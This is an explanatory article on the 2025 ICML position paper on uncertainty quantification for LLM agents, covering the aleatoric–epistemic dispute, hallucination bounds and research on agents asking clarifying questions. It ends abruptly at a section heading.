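# "Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large Language Model Agents": the ICML 2025 Position Paper and the Debate on Its Claims

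## The paper, its authors' claim and the concepts behind it

*Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large Language Model Agents* is a 2025 paper about how chatbots and similar systems should handle uncertain answers. A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text after training on a very large amount of writing. An LLM agent is an LLM that acts over several turns by talking with a user, calling tools such as a search engine or a database, or both. Uncertainty quantification methods estimate how unsure a model is of an output. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) argue that the field of uncertainty quantification took its main concepts from simpler systems and that these concepts fit conversational agents badly.

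Michael Kirchhof worked at the University of Tübingen and has since moved to Apple; Gjergji Kasneci and Enkelejda Kasneci are at the Technical University of Munich. They posted a preprint in May 2025, and the final version appeared in the proceedings of ICML, the International Conference on Machine Learning, held in Vancouver that July. The first half grew out of a blog post, *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, which the three had presented in April at ICLR, another large machine-learning conference. The post reviews conflicting definitions, and much of it reappears almost word for word in the paper. It ended with looser suggestions to study the sources of uncertainty, rethink the metrics and explore the ambiguities of language. The paper replaces these with a research programme built around the conversation with a user, and a section on opposing views.

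A position paper at ICML argues for what the field should do, whereas an ordinary research paper reports what its authors have achieved. Kirchhof and colleagues accordingly ran no experiments and based their case on small worked examples and other people's findings. In its call for papers, ICML told reviewers to consider whether a position deserves discussion, even if they disagree with it. It also required every position paper to describe and answer at least one viable opposing position, not a straw man, which is why the paper includes such a section.

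### Forecasts and coins

A weather forecast is uncertainty quantification in everyday form. "Rain tomorrow, 70 percent" is more use to someone planning a picnic than "rain tomorrow", provided the 70 means something. It does if rain falls on about 70 percent of the days for which the forecaster announced 70 percent, and likewise for every other figure. This match between stated confidence and the observed rate of being right is calibration. For a model that attaches a confidence $c$ to each answer, with $Y=1$ when the answer is right, it requires

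$$\Pr(Y=1 \mid c=p)=p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ the model reports.}$$

Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) points out that even a constant forecast can be calibrated. In a town where it rains on 30 percent of days, a forecaster who says "30 percent" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help people tell which days are more likely to be wet.

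Researchers commonly divide total uncertainty, called predictive uncertainty, into two parts. They usually describe aleatoric uncertainty as irreducible, because it comes from data that are noisy or lack the needed information, and epistemic uncertainty as reducible, because it comes from what the model does not know.

To put numbers on these, most work uses entropy, a measure in bits of how spread out a probability distribution is:

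$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y).$$

The toss of a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, and a coin with two heads has none. Mutual information is the number of bits of uncertainty about one quantity that disappear, on average, when one learns another:

$$I(Y;\Theta) = H(Y) - \mathbb{E}_{\Theta}\left[H(Y\mid\Theta)\right].$$

Suppose $Y$ is the result of a coin toss and $\Theta$ is the identity of the coin, which was drawn at random from a bag. If every coin in the bag is fair, the toss has 1 bit of entropy and inspecting the coin removes none of it, so the mutual information is zero. If half the coins have two heads and half have two tails, the toss still has 1 bit of entropy, but inspecting the coin removes all of it, so the mutual information is 1 bit. If half the coins land heads 90% of the time and half land tails 90% of the time,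 inspecting the coin leaves 0.47 bits of entropy, so the mutual information is 0.53 bits.

Moving one term across gives the decomposition at the centre of the dispute:

$$\underbrace{H(Y)}_{\text{predictive}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\Theta}\left[H(Y\mid\Theta)\right]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(Y;\Theta)}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

For a machine-learning model, $\Theta$ stands for the model's parameters, and the bag holds all the models that fit the training data, weighted by how well they fit. This is one of several definitions in use, some of which contradict each other. It is awkward to apply to an LLM because a developer deploys one model rather than a bag. Lin and colleagues note that the formula, taken literally, then gives an epistemic term of zero and counts all uncertainty as aleatoric, even when it comes from missing knowledge. Researchers work around this by approximating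 the bag, for example with several lightly retrained variants of one model.

### From a classifier to an agent

These tools were developed for models with fixed inputs and outputs. An image classifier, for example, receives one picture and returns one probability per category. If the picture is blurred, the most the classifier can do is spread its probabilities more evenly.

An agent has more options than a classifier for handling uncertainty. It can ask for clarification when a question is vague, or look up facts that its training did not supply. Because its output is language, it can also explain which answers remain possible, why it cannot choose between them and what information would settle the matter. An agent can use an uncertainty estimate to decide what to do next, whereas for a classifier the estimate is the end product. Each reply from the user also adds to the agent's input, so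 the amount of uncertainty changes during the conversation. Kirchhof and colleagues argue that the kind of uncertainty changes too.

Their paper mostly means chatbots talking with a user. It mentions retrieval of documents, but the other party in its examples is a person. Much of the work of 2026 concerns agents that use tools over many steps. Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, take the case of a flight-booking agent, which asks for the customer's ID, queries the airline's database and must then decide whether to book or to ask first about dates, budget and layovers. A premature booking costs money. They therefore want an uncertainty for the whole trajectory, meaning the full sequence of the agent's actions and the replies it receives during the task. With entropy as the measure $U$, the total is a sum:

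$$U(\text{trajectory}) = U(\text{request}) + \sum_{i=1}^{T}\left[\,U(\text{action}_i) + U(\text{reply}_i)\,\right],$$

where each term is conditional on what has happened so far. Most methods for LLMs estimate just one piece of this, the uncertainty of a single answer given a single question.

Those methods do poorly when applied to a whole trajectory. Oh and colleagues tested three of them with two models, GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5, on simulated customer-service tasks, and measured how well the estimates separated failed runs from successful ones. On a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect separation, the results ranged from 0.47 to 0.69. Neither model is still among the leaders, so the exact figures may be out of date.

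Long runs also raise a problem that single answers do not, because good estimates at every step can combine into a bad estimate for the whole run. Lin and colleagues illustrate this with a coin. If an agent's task has two steps that each succeed half the time, and the agent reports 50 percent confidence at each, both reports are calibrated. Multiplying them gives a 25 percent chance of finishing the task. But if both steps succeed when the same toss lands heads, the true chance is 50 percent, and if the second step succeeds exactly when the first fails, it is zero.

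In their collection of 120 papers, work on agents is almost absent before 2024, surges through 2025 and grows fast into 2026. An argument about conversation does not apply to all of this work, because some agents interact with tools such as databases. Unlike a user, a database has no intentions to clarify and cannot lose patience, but it may return stale or partial records. Later evidence from tool-using agents therefore bears on the 2025 paper only to the extent that tool use resembles conversation.

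### Are wrong answers unavoidable?

Kirchhof and colleagues open with the premise that wrong outputs can never be fully prevented, so uncertainty needs to be quantified. For the premise, they cite three works from 2024, including Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, which uses "hallucinate" to mean producing a plausible falsehood. Its theorem covers arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday, that can't be inferred from patterns in the training data.

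A follow-up with OpenAI researchers made the result more general and its limits clearer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare producing true statements with the easier job of judging whether a given statement is valid. They prove that

$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{judge}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta.$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the share of the model's outputs that are false, and $\text{err}_{\text{judge}}$ is how often the same model misclassifies statements when used as a judge. The fraction is the number of valid statements divided by the number of plausible errors. It is small for birthdays, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration, though in a different sense from the forecaster's. It is small if text to which the model assigns a fairly high probability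 is as common in the model's output as in the source of its training data. Ordinary pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, pushes $\delta$ towards zero. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, this means that if 20 percent of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

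The same formula allows a model to avoid hallucinating if its $\delta$ is large. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that uses a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but its $\delta$ is large because its output looks nothing like ordinary text. They conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have been through pretraining and nothing more. In the article that accompanied the paper, OpenAI (2025) rejected the general claim that hallucination is inevitable, arguing that a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

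On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's GPT-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52 percent of the questions, got 22 percent right and got 26 percent wrong. The older o4-mini declined 1 percent, got 24 percent right and got 75 percent wrong, so its accuracy was 2 points higher and its error rate 49 points higher. Since these are different models, the comparison does not isolate the effect of abstaining, but a later experiment comes closer. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) had four leading models of the time answer each of 4,326 questions twice, asked the same model whether its two answers agreed, and counted a disagreement as an abstention. All four models gave fewer wrong answers, but also fewer correct ones.

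A system that declines every question makes no errors, so Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, asks how much a system can answer without making any. In a formal theory rich enough for Gödel's incompleteness theorem to apply, no computer program asked whether statements are true can answer yes to every provable statement and no to every refutable one, even if it may abstain on all the rest. This is a worst-case result, and Imamura notes that it does not estimate how often real systems err. The limit does not apply to simpler theories, such as arithmetic with addition alone.

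Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, find that a model that assigns probability to statements outside its training data will, with high probability, hallucinate, even if it gives up calibration. More data alone does not fix this. Their proof assumes that true statements are rare among possible ones and that nothing indicates which unseen statements are more likely to be true. A calculator or a search engine provides that information, so the theorem applies most strongly to models that answer from memory.

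A model can make few errors without recalling many facts. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* benchmark measures both factual recall and how often a model guesses wrongly when it should have abstained. In one 2026 ranking, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate of such guesses, at 1 percent, while the most accurate model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, answered 67 percent of the questions correctly.

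The premise is therefore too strong as worded. A system can avoid wrong answers by giving fewer answers. The theorems only rule out avoiding them while answering everything, or while saying new things with no means of checking them. This correction weakens the paper's argument only a little, because a model that should decline when it is unsure needs an estimate of when it is unsure, which is uncertainty quantification. OpenAI also lists ambiguities that someone has to clear up among the reasons why no model can answer some questions, and Kirchhof and colleagues build on this same case.

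### The claim

Their claim has two parts. The first is that the split into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty fails for LLM agents, because its definitions conflict and because, in a conversation, nobody can say once and for all which uncertainty is reducible. The second is that researchers should pursue three directions: underspecification uncertainty, interactive learning and output uncertainty. Underspecification uncertainty arises because the user has not fully stated the task or the relevant facts. Interactive learning is the paper's term for asking follow-up questions to solve the current problem better, without retraining the model. Output uncertainty covers the doubt left at the end and how the agent communicates it. A reader can accept either part of the claim without the other, since an agent that asks good questions may still use the old decomposition internally. The paper also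 addresses the opposing views that the two traditional terms remain valid, that training on recorded interactions is enough to teach a model what to ask, and that agents should state their uncertainty as a number.

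## Whether the aleatoric and epistemic split survives in a conversation

Kirchhof and colleagues list seven definitions of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, each with supporters in the literature:

| Term | Definition |
|---|---|
| Epistemic | How many models the learner still considers possible |
| Epistemic | How much the possible models disagree about the output |
| Epistemic | How far the input lies from the training data |
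| Epistemic | What remains of the total uncertainty after subtracting the aleatoric part |
| Aleatoric | The risk of error that the best model of a chosen type would still carry with unlimited data |
| Aleatoric | How much the true output varies for a given input, whatever the model |
| Both | Labels with which practitioners signal which uncertainties they mean to reduce |

"Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large Language Model Agents" argues that definitions of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty conflict, that the usual estimates fail to separate the two, and that the distinction does not hold up in conversation. Only the last argument is specific to chatbots.

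### A coin with two possible biases

A learner has to predict the toss of a coin that lands heads with an unknown probability $\theta$. It is certain that $\theta$ is either 0 or 1, and it considers both values equally likely. The entropy decomposition from the previous section, which Kirchhof and colleagues take from a 2018 paper by Stefan Depeweg and co-authors, gives this learner maximum epistemic uncertainty. As with the bag of two-headed and two-tailed coins, the toss has 1 bit of entropy, all of it mutual information, so the aleatoric part is zero.

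Compare a learner that finds every value of $\theta$ between 0 and 1 equally likely. For this learner, too, the next toss has an entropy of 1 bit. But knowing $\theta$ would usually leave some doubt about the toss. With $h(\theta)$ as the entropy of a coin of bias $\theta$, the average doubt left is

$$\int_0^1 h(\theta)\,d\theta = \frac{1}{2\ln 2} \approx 0.72 \text{ bits},$$

which leaves only 0.28 bits for the epistemic part.

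Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, think these scores are the wrong way round. A uniform belief usually represents complete ignorance, yet the formula counts most of its uncertainty as aleatoric. The learner with only two possibilities left knows that the coin always lands the same way, but still gets the higher epistemic score. They conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses rather than ignorance. One of the axioms they propose for a better measure requires epistemic uncertainty to be greatest for the uniform belief.

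Kirchhof and colleagues write that these axioms force the epistemic uncertainty of the two-point belief to be zero or close to it. The axioms do not imply this, because they require a value of zero only when the learner has settled on a single $\theta$. Under another axiom, spreading a belief out without moving its average must not lower epistemic uncertainty, and in a stricter version must raise it. Replacing each $\theta$ in the uniform belief by 1 with probability $\theta$, and by 0 otherwise, leaves every average unchanged and produces exactly the two-point belief. So the two-point belief must score at least as high as the uniform one, which already has the maximum. The weak version of the axiom therefore produces a tie, and the strict version a contradiction. The lower ranking of the two-point belief comes only from the axiom authors' commentary on the example.

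The conflict is therefore real but much smaller than Kirchhof and colleagues' phrase "maximal or minimal" suggests. Two of Wimmer's co-authors soon revised the axioms in *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification* (Sale, Bengs and colleagues, 2023). Under the revised axioms, the two-point belief has the most epistemic uncertainty of all beliefs with no aleatoric part. But a 2024 paper on variance-based measures, with the same main title, restates the old axiom. All three epistemic measures compared in *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) fail the old axiom.

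Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026) reply directly to Kirchhof and colleagues in the appendix of *JUCAL*, a paper on calibrating ensembles, which are groups of separately trained models. They count both beliefs as very high epistemic uncertainty and think it seldom matters which is higher. They also give a practical reason not to read much into the two-point belief. Common neural networks tend to give extreme probabilities far from their training data, so an ensemble split between "certainly heads" and "certainly tails" usually means that the input is unfamiliar rather than that the coin is rigged.

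### A straight line through curved data

The second example concerns aleatoric uncertainty. Suppose the data follow a curve but the model can only fit straight lines. Some error will remain however much data one collects. This error is aleatoric if aleatoric uncertainty means the risk that remains with the best model of the chosen type. It is not aleatoric if the term means the variation in the true output, because a curved model would remove the error. The choice of definition matters in practice because a practitioner who labels the error irreducible may never try a better model.

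Heiss and colleagues answer that the inconsistency disappears when models are expressive enough, because a large enough neural network can approximate practically any function. This is a good reply for LLMs in principle, but the universal approximation theorem guarantees only that a suitable network exists, not that training will find it.

A more expressive model does not remove every such ambiguity. Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, consider an ensemble whose members disagree. Suppose one member assigns all its probability to heads and the other to tails. If a developer plans to deploy one of them, the 1 bit of disagreement is uncertainty about which model to use, which counts as epistemic. If the developer deploys their average, the predictor gives each outcome a probability of 50%, and the same bit becomes part of its entropy, which people conventionally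 call aleatoric. Alamri and colleagues do not regard this as a contradiction. They derive many of the competing measures from a single formula by varying the loss function, which scores errors, and the assumptions about the model. If they are right, the number of definitions is not evidence against the split, but a label means little until its user has stated the loss function and assumptions behind it.

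### Whether the estimates can be told apart

Kirchhof and colleagues also cite an experiment from *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, in which Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) reimplemented 19 uncertainty methods for image classifiers and tested them on 13 tasks using two image datasets, ImageNet-1k and the smaller CIFAR-10. Twelve of the methods yield a spread of possible predictions, which the entropy decomposition requires. For each of these twelve, the researchers split the uncertainty about every image into aleatoric and epistemic parts and compared how the two parts ranked the images. A rank correlation of 1 means an identical order. The correlations ran from 0.78 to 0.99 on ImageNet, and eleven of the twelve methods reached at least 0.93 on CIFAR-10. The 2025 paper gives the range as 0.8 to 0.999.

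Such figures could mean that the two concepts coincide or that the formula fails to separate them. Mucsányi and colleagues blame the decomposition formulas, and their benchmark results support that explanation. Some correlation was unavoidable because ambiguous pictures come from regions where ImageNet has fewer training examples, but they put this part at 0.45 at most. They also paired two estimators built separately, the entropy of an ordinary classifier's output and the Mahalanobis method, which scores how unusual an input is compared with the training data. The correlation between these was only 0.15. The Mahalanobis score was the best at spotting corrupted pictures, their test of epistemic uncertainty, and it was unrelated to how much human annotators disagreed about a picture, their measure of aleatoric uncertainty. It had an unfair advantage in the first test because its training included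 corruptions of the same severity, and its lead vanished when the severity changed. Even so, such a pair of estimators could hardly exist if the concepts were the same.

Other experiments also suggest that the problem lies in the estimators. When Wimmer and colleagues enlarged the training set from 1 percent of the available pictures to all of them, the aleatoric estimate started high and fell in three of four cases, although the pictures were no clearer. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) shows that disagreement within an ensemble can depend on how the models were trained rather than on epistemic uncertainty. In one experiment, the disagreement shrank by three orders of magnitude while the true epistemic uncertainty did not change.

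Estimates can also behave as the two concepts imply. Heiss and colleagues compared ensembles of language models fine-tuned on smaller and larger sets of labelled texts. More data lowered the epistemic estimate on all six tasks with 50 models per ensemble, and on five of the six with five models. The aleatoric estimate rose on average but fell on some tasks. Heiss and colleagues call these experiments far too limited, but the two estimates clearly responded differently to the added data.

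Kirchhof and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that a model that lacks knowledge about a subject also lacks knowledge of how noisy the subject is, so an error in one estimate spreads to the other. This makes the two quantities hard to measure separately, but it doesn't make them the same quantity. Since all of this evidence comes from classifiers, we can infer little from it about what happens when a model can ask a question.

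### When the user can answer back

A user asks, "When did the first Harry Potter movie come out?" The date depends on the country, which the user has not named. Assume that four countries are equally likely, that the film opened on a different date in each, and that the agent knows all four dates. Its uncertainty about the right answer is

$$H(Y) = \log_2 4 = 2 \text{ bits}.$$

Once the user names the country, it is zero.

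One can argue that the 2 bits were aleatoric, because the text at that point in the conversation did not contain the information and no model could have extracted it. On this view, the follow-up question replaced the input with a clearer one rather than reducing the uncertainty. One can equally argue that the 2 bits were epistemic, because the agent could remove them by asking, and did.

Kirchhof and colleagues trace the problem to structural engineering. *Aleatory or epistemic? Does it matter?*, a 2009 paper by Armen Der Kiureghian and Ove Ditlevsen, discusses models that gain information step by step. If their reasoning is applied to a chatbot, the uncertainty is epistemic while the agent intends to keep asking questions and aleatoric once it stops. If it later thinks of another question, the uncertainty becomes epistemic again. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen concluded that the labels depend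 on which uncertainties a modeller chooses to reduce, and do not describe two kinds of uncertainty in the world.

The original example concerned tables of data, where a new piece of information means a new column. Kirchhof and colleagues think the chatbot version is more revealing, because a new column changes the space of possible inputs, whereas a conversation remains a string of text after the reply. This difference seems minor, since in both cases the model learns one more fact, and the entropy given that fact is lower.

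How the entropy formula splits the uncertainty depends on what $\Theta$ stands for. It usually stands for the model's parameters. In that case, every plausible model has learned the four dates and gives each a probability of one quarter, so learning which model is right would not reduce the uncertainty, and all 2 bits are aleatoric. If $\Theta$ stands for the user's country, all 2 bits are epistemic.

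### Reducible by what?

Kirchhof and colleagues reject the use of the aleatoric and epistemic split in interactive conversation, but they agree with its defenders that the terms remain useful while a model is in training, especially in active learning, where a developer chooses which examples to pay people to label. They also agree that the terms convey roughly what a method is for, and they ask only that authors define them.

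Heiss and colleagues offer a definition that would work there too, in which aleatoric uncertainty can be reduced. More training observations (rows in a table) reduce epistemic uncertainty, while more facts about each case (columns) reduce aleatoric uncertainty on average. The user's country is a fact about the case, so the 2 bits were aleatoric all along and the question reduced them. The distinction was also useful in their experiments with text classifiers, where adjusting the two kinds of uncertainty separately improved a standard measure of predictive quality by up to 15 percent over the best existing calibration methods.

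The split could help an agent decide whether to search or ask the user. In a variation on the film example, suppose the agent knows the date for three of the countries but is unsure which of two dates is right for the fourth. Its total uncertainty is now 2.25 bits. With $\Theta$ as the parameters, 2 bits are aleatoric and 0.25 bits are epistemic. The agent can find the missing date with a search engine, but only the user can supply the country.

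If a user asks how a fair coin will land tomorrow, the 1 bit of uncertainty is also aleatoric, but no reply from the user would reduce it. An agent that sees only the aleatoric figure cannot tell whether a follow-up question is worth asking, which is one reason Kirchhof and colleagues want to treat underspecification separately. Heiss and colleagues also admit that their definition depends on what counts as one observation. In hospital data, measuring the same patient more often reduces aleatoric uncertainty if an observation is a patient, but epistemic uncertainty if it is a single measurement. Conversations have the same ambiguity because an observation could be a whole dialogue or a single turn.

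Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, presented at the same ICML, remove the ambiguity by building the plan for gathering data into the definition. They begin with a decision and a loss function. Uncertainty, $h$, is the loss that an agent expects from the action that looks best given its current beliefs. If the action is to state a single number and the loss is the squared error, $h$ is the variance; if the action is to state probabilities and the loss is logarithmic, $h$ is the entropy. They then ask how far $h$ would fall, on average, if the agent gathered data under a policy $\pi$:

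$$\underbrace{h[p_n] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[h[p_\infty]\right]}_{\text{reducible}} \;=\; \underbrace{h[p_n]}_{\text{total}} \;-\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[h[p_\infty]\right]}_{\text{irreducible}}.$$

Here $p_n$ is the agent's current belief, after $n$ pieces of data, and $p_\infty$ is its belief after following the policy forever. Because infinite data is unavailable, they recommend estimating the reduction from a limited amount, which for a chatbot could be a single reply. Their definition allows any way of learning from data, including in-context learning, in which a model learns from its input text.

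In the original film example, a policy of asking for the country makes all 2 bits of uncertainty reducible, while a policy of reading more film encyclopedias makes none of it reducible. The reducible amount also depends on the loss. If the user only wants the year, and the film opened in the same year in all four countries, the agent has no relevant uncertainty to reduce and so no reason to ask for the country.

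Young reaches a similar position by proof. In his example, all the training data come from one region, where the labels are coin flips, but the label to be predicted lies in a second region and equals a hidden bit. Measured by mutual information, all the uncertainty about the bit is epistemic. More training data would not reduce it, but one observation from the second region would remove it. Epistemic uncertainty therefore cannot be defined both as mutual information and as whatever more training data would remove. Young divides it into a part that more of the same data can reduce and a part that only data from a different source can reduce. The user's country resembles the hidden bit because the agent could read the whole internet without learning it but could learn it from one reply.

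The paradox disappears once we specify which data could reduce the uncertainty, because the two sides had different data in mind. This also concedes much of what Kirchhof and colleagues wanted. Young observes that defending the old definition by saying "reducible by some data or other" means giving up its original form, and Bickford Smith and colleagues want their view to replace the aleatoric–epistemic one. But the dependence on data does not support the 2025 paper's further claim that the line between reducible and irreducible is "ultimately subjective". Once a developer has chosen which questions an agent may ask and which databases it may search, how much uncertainty those actions would remove is a matter of fact, even if it is hard to estimate.

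Researchers could test whether agents need more than two categories of uncertainty, though no experiment can settle what "aleatoric" and "epistemic" should mean. They could write questions with a known missing piece: a fact that only the user has, a fact in a database, or the outcome of a chance event that nobody can know. They could then check whether an agent's uncertainty estimates fall after the right action and stay level after the wrong one, much as Mucsányi and colleagues checked estimates against corrupted images and human disagreement. The test would compare an agent that chooses its next step using an aleatoric and an epistemic score with one that uses a separate estimate for each available action. If both chose equally well, the case against the split would fail even for chatbots. If the agent with two scores kept asking users about outcomes they could not know, such as a future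 coin flip, the split would be too coarse for conversation.

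## Whether agents can notice missing information and ask for it

Kirchhof and colleagues use the term "task underspecification" for cases where the agent cannot tell which task the user has in mind. For example, a user who pastes a French paragraph into a chatbot and types "Fix this" may want better French or an English translation. In context underspecification, the task is clear but a fact is missing, like the country in the question about the Harry Potter film. Unlike a table of data, a conversation has no finite list of facts that might matter.

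To describe the effect of an unknown task, they average over all tasks $t$ that the user might mean. The probability of an output $y$, given the conversation $x$, is

$$P(y \mid x) = \int P(y \mid t)\,P(t \mid x)\,dt.$$

The first factor should be $P(y \mid t, x)$. As written, it makes the output depend only on the task, so every translation request would get the same reply regardless of the text. This error does not affect the argument.

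Suppose that correcting and translating are equally likely, and let $y$ be the event that the reply opens in French. When correcting, the agent opens in French 90 percent of the time, since it sometimes starts with a remark in English. When translating, it does so 10 percent of the time. Then

$$P(\text{French} \mid x) = 0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.5,$$

which is 1 bit of uncertainty. Once the agent knows the task, 0.47 bits remain, so the unknown task accounts for 0.53 bits. These are the numbers of the bag of 90-percent coins, with the task in place of the coin. The 0.47 bits only concern how to begin, and a question to the user about them would be pointless.

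They also argue that training cannot eliminate this uncertainty, because it arises during use from what the user has left out. Even a model that could answer every question correctly would lack the information to tell which one the user meant. Training can still reduce the uncertainty. A model trained on many such requests may learn that people who write "fix this" under a French paragraph mostly want corrections, which sharpens $P(t \mid x)$, but those requests don't show what this user wants today.

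### Choosing a question

"Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large Language Model Agents" proposes interactive learning, in which an agent asks for the information it lacks. Unlike active learning, which aims to improve the model in general, interactive learning serves the current request and relies on answers from the user, who may not know them or may tire of the questions.

Kirchhof and colleagues suggest choosing questions by their estimated mutual information. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, write this out as the expected information gain of a question $Q$:

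$$I(G; A \mid Q, x) = \mathbb{E}_{A}\left[H(G \mid x) - H(G \mid x, Q, A)\right],$$

where $G$ is the user's goal and $A$ the answer. Suppose a user wants a restaurant table on Friday, and four intentions are equally likely: lunch indoors, lunch on the terrace, dinner indoors and dinner on the terrace. The agent starts with 2 bits of uncertainty. "Lunch or dinner?" leaves two possibilities, or 1 bit, whatever the answer, so it gains 1 bit. "Do you want lunch on the terrace?" settles everything if the answer is yes, which happens one time in four, and otherwise leaves three possibilities, or 1.58 bits. Its gain is

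$$2 - \left(\tfrac{1}{4}\times 0 + \tfrac{3}{4}\times 1.58\right) \approx 0.81 \text{ bits}.$$

If the user had asked for a table for dinner, two possibilities would remain, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. Asking "Lunch or dinner?" would not reduce it, because the request already gives the answer. A question also provides less information when the user may not know the answer. In the original example, if the user is booking for a friend and can answer "Lunch or dinner?" only half the time, the question provides 0.5 bits on average.

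Real users have far more than four possible goals, so agents have to approximate the information gained by asking a question. *BED-LLM* (2025), which Kirchhof co-authored, estimates this gain for candidate questions as a conversation proceeds, and it substantially outperformed earlier methods.

### What asking costs

Information gain does not measure how much of the user's time a question takes. Kirchhof and colleagues describe three ways an agent can misjudge how much to ask. It can ask so many questions that the user loses interest. It can ask none and give a vague or very long answer that covers every case. Or it can silently fill the gaps with its own assumptions, so that the user does not know what the answer depends on.

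Asking too many questions can lower an agent's success rate even when no user loses patience. Deng and colleagues varied how many questions an agent could ask in simulated customer-service tasks. Average success rose from about 15 percent with no questions to over 21 percent at a moderate limit, then levelled off or fell as the limit increased. They suspect that redundant exchanges distract the agent.

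Silent assumptions are common in agents that search the web and write long reports. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, removed details such as the time period or the technical term from research questions and gave both versions to three agents: DR Tulu, Tongyi DeepResearch and GPT-5.4 with search tools. The reports on the vaguer questions met the original need less well, but their citations were no less accurate. Most often the agents gave no sign of noticing a gap, and when they did notice one, they usually stated an assumption and carried on.

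Kirchhof and colleagues also argue that asking for missing information makes agents more accessible. A computer scientist can specify a function precisely, but an elderly person or a young student may need the agent to draw out the details. Such users are rare in existing datasets, and the evidence that they need this help is suggestive but limited. Wen and colleagues studied the logs of three junior researchers and found 176 cases in which a reworded question contained something the first version lacked. In 37 percent of these cases, the addition was precise terminology, which a newcomer may not know to provide. The study had no experts for comparison. *SWE-Journey* (2026) describes a single case in which a simulated non-programmer asked for a repair to a forum's file uploads. Claude Opus 5 asked a clarifying question and made the right change, while GPT-5.6 Sol started well but went off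 course because of vague follow-up messages.

### Are recorded conversations enough?

The opposing view is that agents can learn to ask for missing information without new research. On this view, if a model's training data contain enough conversations in which a service agent asks for an order number at the right moment, the model will learn to do the same by predicting the next word. Kirchhof and colleagues accept this for standardised exchanges such as filling in a form. In other exchanges, they argue, a model may ask a question because it usually comes next in similar conversations, even though the user has already answered it. They add that no metric measures whether a question reflects what the model does not know, and that people in recorded conversations may not ask well themselves.

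Li, Wu and Meng (2026) tested both sides' claims in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* They trained small Qwen2.5 models to imitate about 1,300 clarification dialogues, then gave them 1,952 questions about financial documents. Some of the questions left out a detail, such as the year. The models answered better than before the training but never asked anything.

Next they applied CIGAsk, a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out responses and receives rewards. One reward teaches when to ask. The model gains 0.3 points for asking about an ambiguous question and loses 0.3 for failing to. It also loses 0.3 for asking about a clear question, and gets nothing for answering a clear one directly. A second reward teaches how to ask:

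$$\text{gain} = \log P_{\text{ref}}(y^* \mid \text{with the user's reply}) - \log P_{\text{ref}}(y^* \mid \text{without it}).$$

Here $y^*$ is the correct answer and $P_{\text{ref}}$ comes from a frozen copy of the model. This measures the information gained in one actual exchange, so a reply that reveals nothing new scores zero. It is close to the metric that Kirchhof and colleagues said was missing, although it uses the frozen copy's probabilities rather than those of the model being trained.

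The larger, 7-billion-parameter model then asked for clarification on 87.3 percent of ambiguous questions and 26.0 percent of clear ones. Its answer score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, rose from 0.581 after imitation to 0.795. Without the first reward, it asked for clarification on only 17.1 percent of ambiguous questions. Without the second, it still did so on 76.3 percent, but its answers after asking were worse.

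The failure of imitation alone supports the reply to the opposing view, but it is not decisive, because 1,300 dialogues are far fewer than proponents of that view have in mind. For research agents, a large collection may not exist, since Wen and colleagues note that recordings which combine research with well-placed questions are hard to obtain. The experiment also shows that a model can learn this behaviour through training. Information gain was needed to design the reward, but the finished model does not calculate it when talking to a user.

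Deng and colleagues found something similar with a separate small model that decides when to ask the user a question. They trained it on retail tasks with an information-gain reward and attached it to five different agents. Average success rose from 23.6 to 27.3 percent, with 1.2 questions per task. A larger untrained model used the same way asked 2.6 questions per task and did not help. Most of the improvement came in airline tasks, which were absent from the training data, so the model was not just repeating questions from its training, though there were only 50 of these tasks. In *CLEAT* (2026), another trained agent asked for clarification on 85.6 percent of vague instructions and judged correctly whether to ask in 84 percent of all cases.

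Needless questions remain a problem. About 16 percent of the financial questions are ambiguous, so at CIGAsk's rates roughly six in ten of the model's clarifying questions would go to users who had been clear. The same method did better with a Gemma 2 model, which asked for clarification on 81.3 percent of ambiguous questions and 3.1 percent of clear ones, so about one in six of its clarifying questions would be needless. In all these runs, a language model that knew the true intention played the user, whereas real users can be confused or inconsistent. When Li, Wu and Meng trained with a weaker simulator, which gave a fitting reply in only one of eight cases they checked, the share of ambiguous questions that prompted a clarifying question fell to 46.2 percent.

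### How often agents notice a gap

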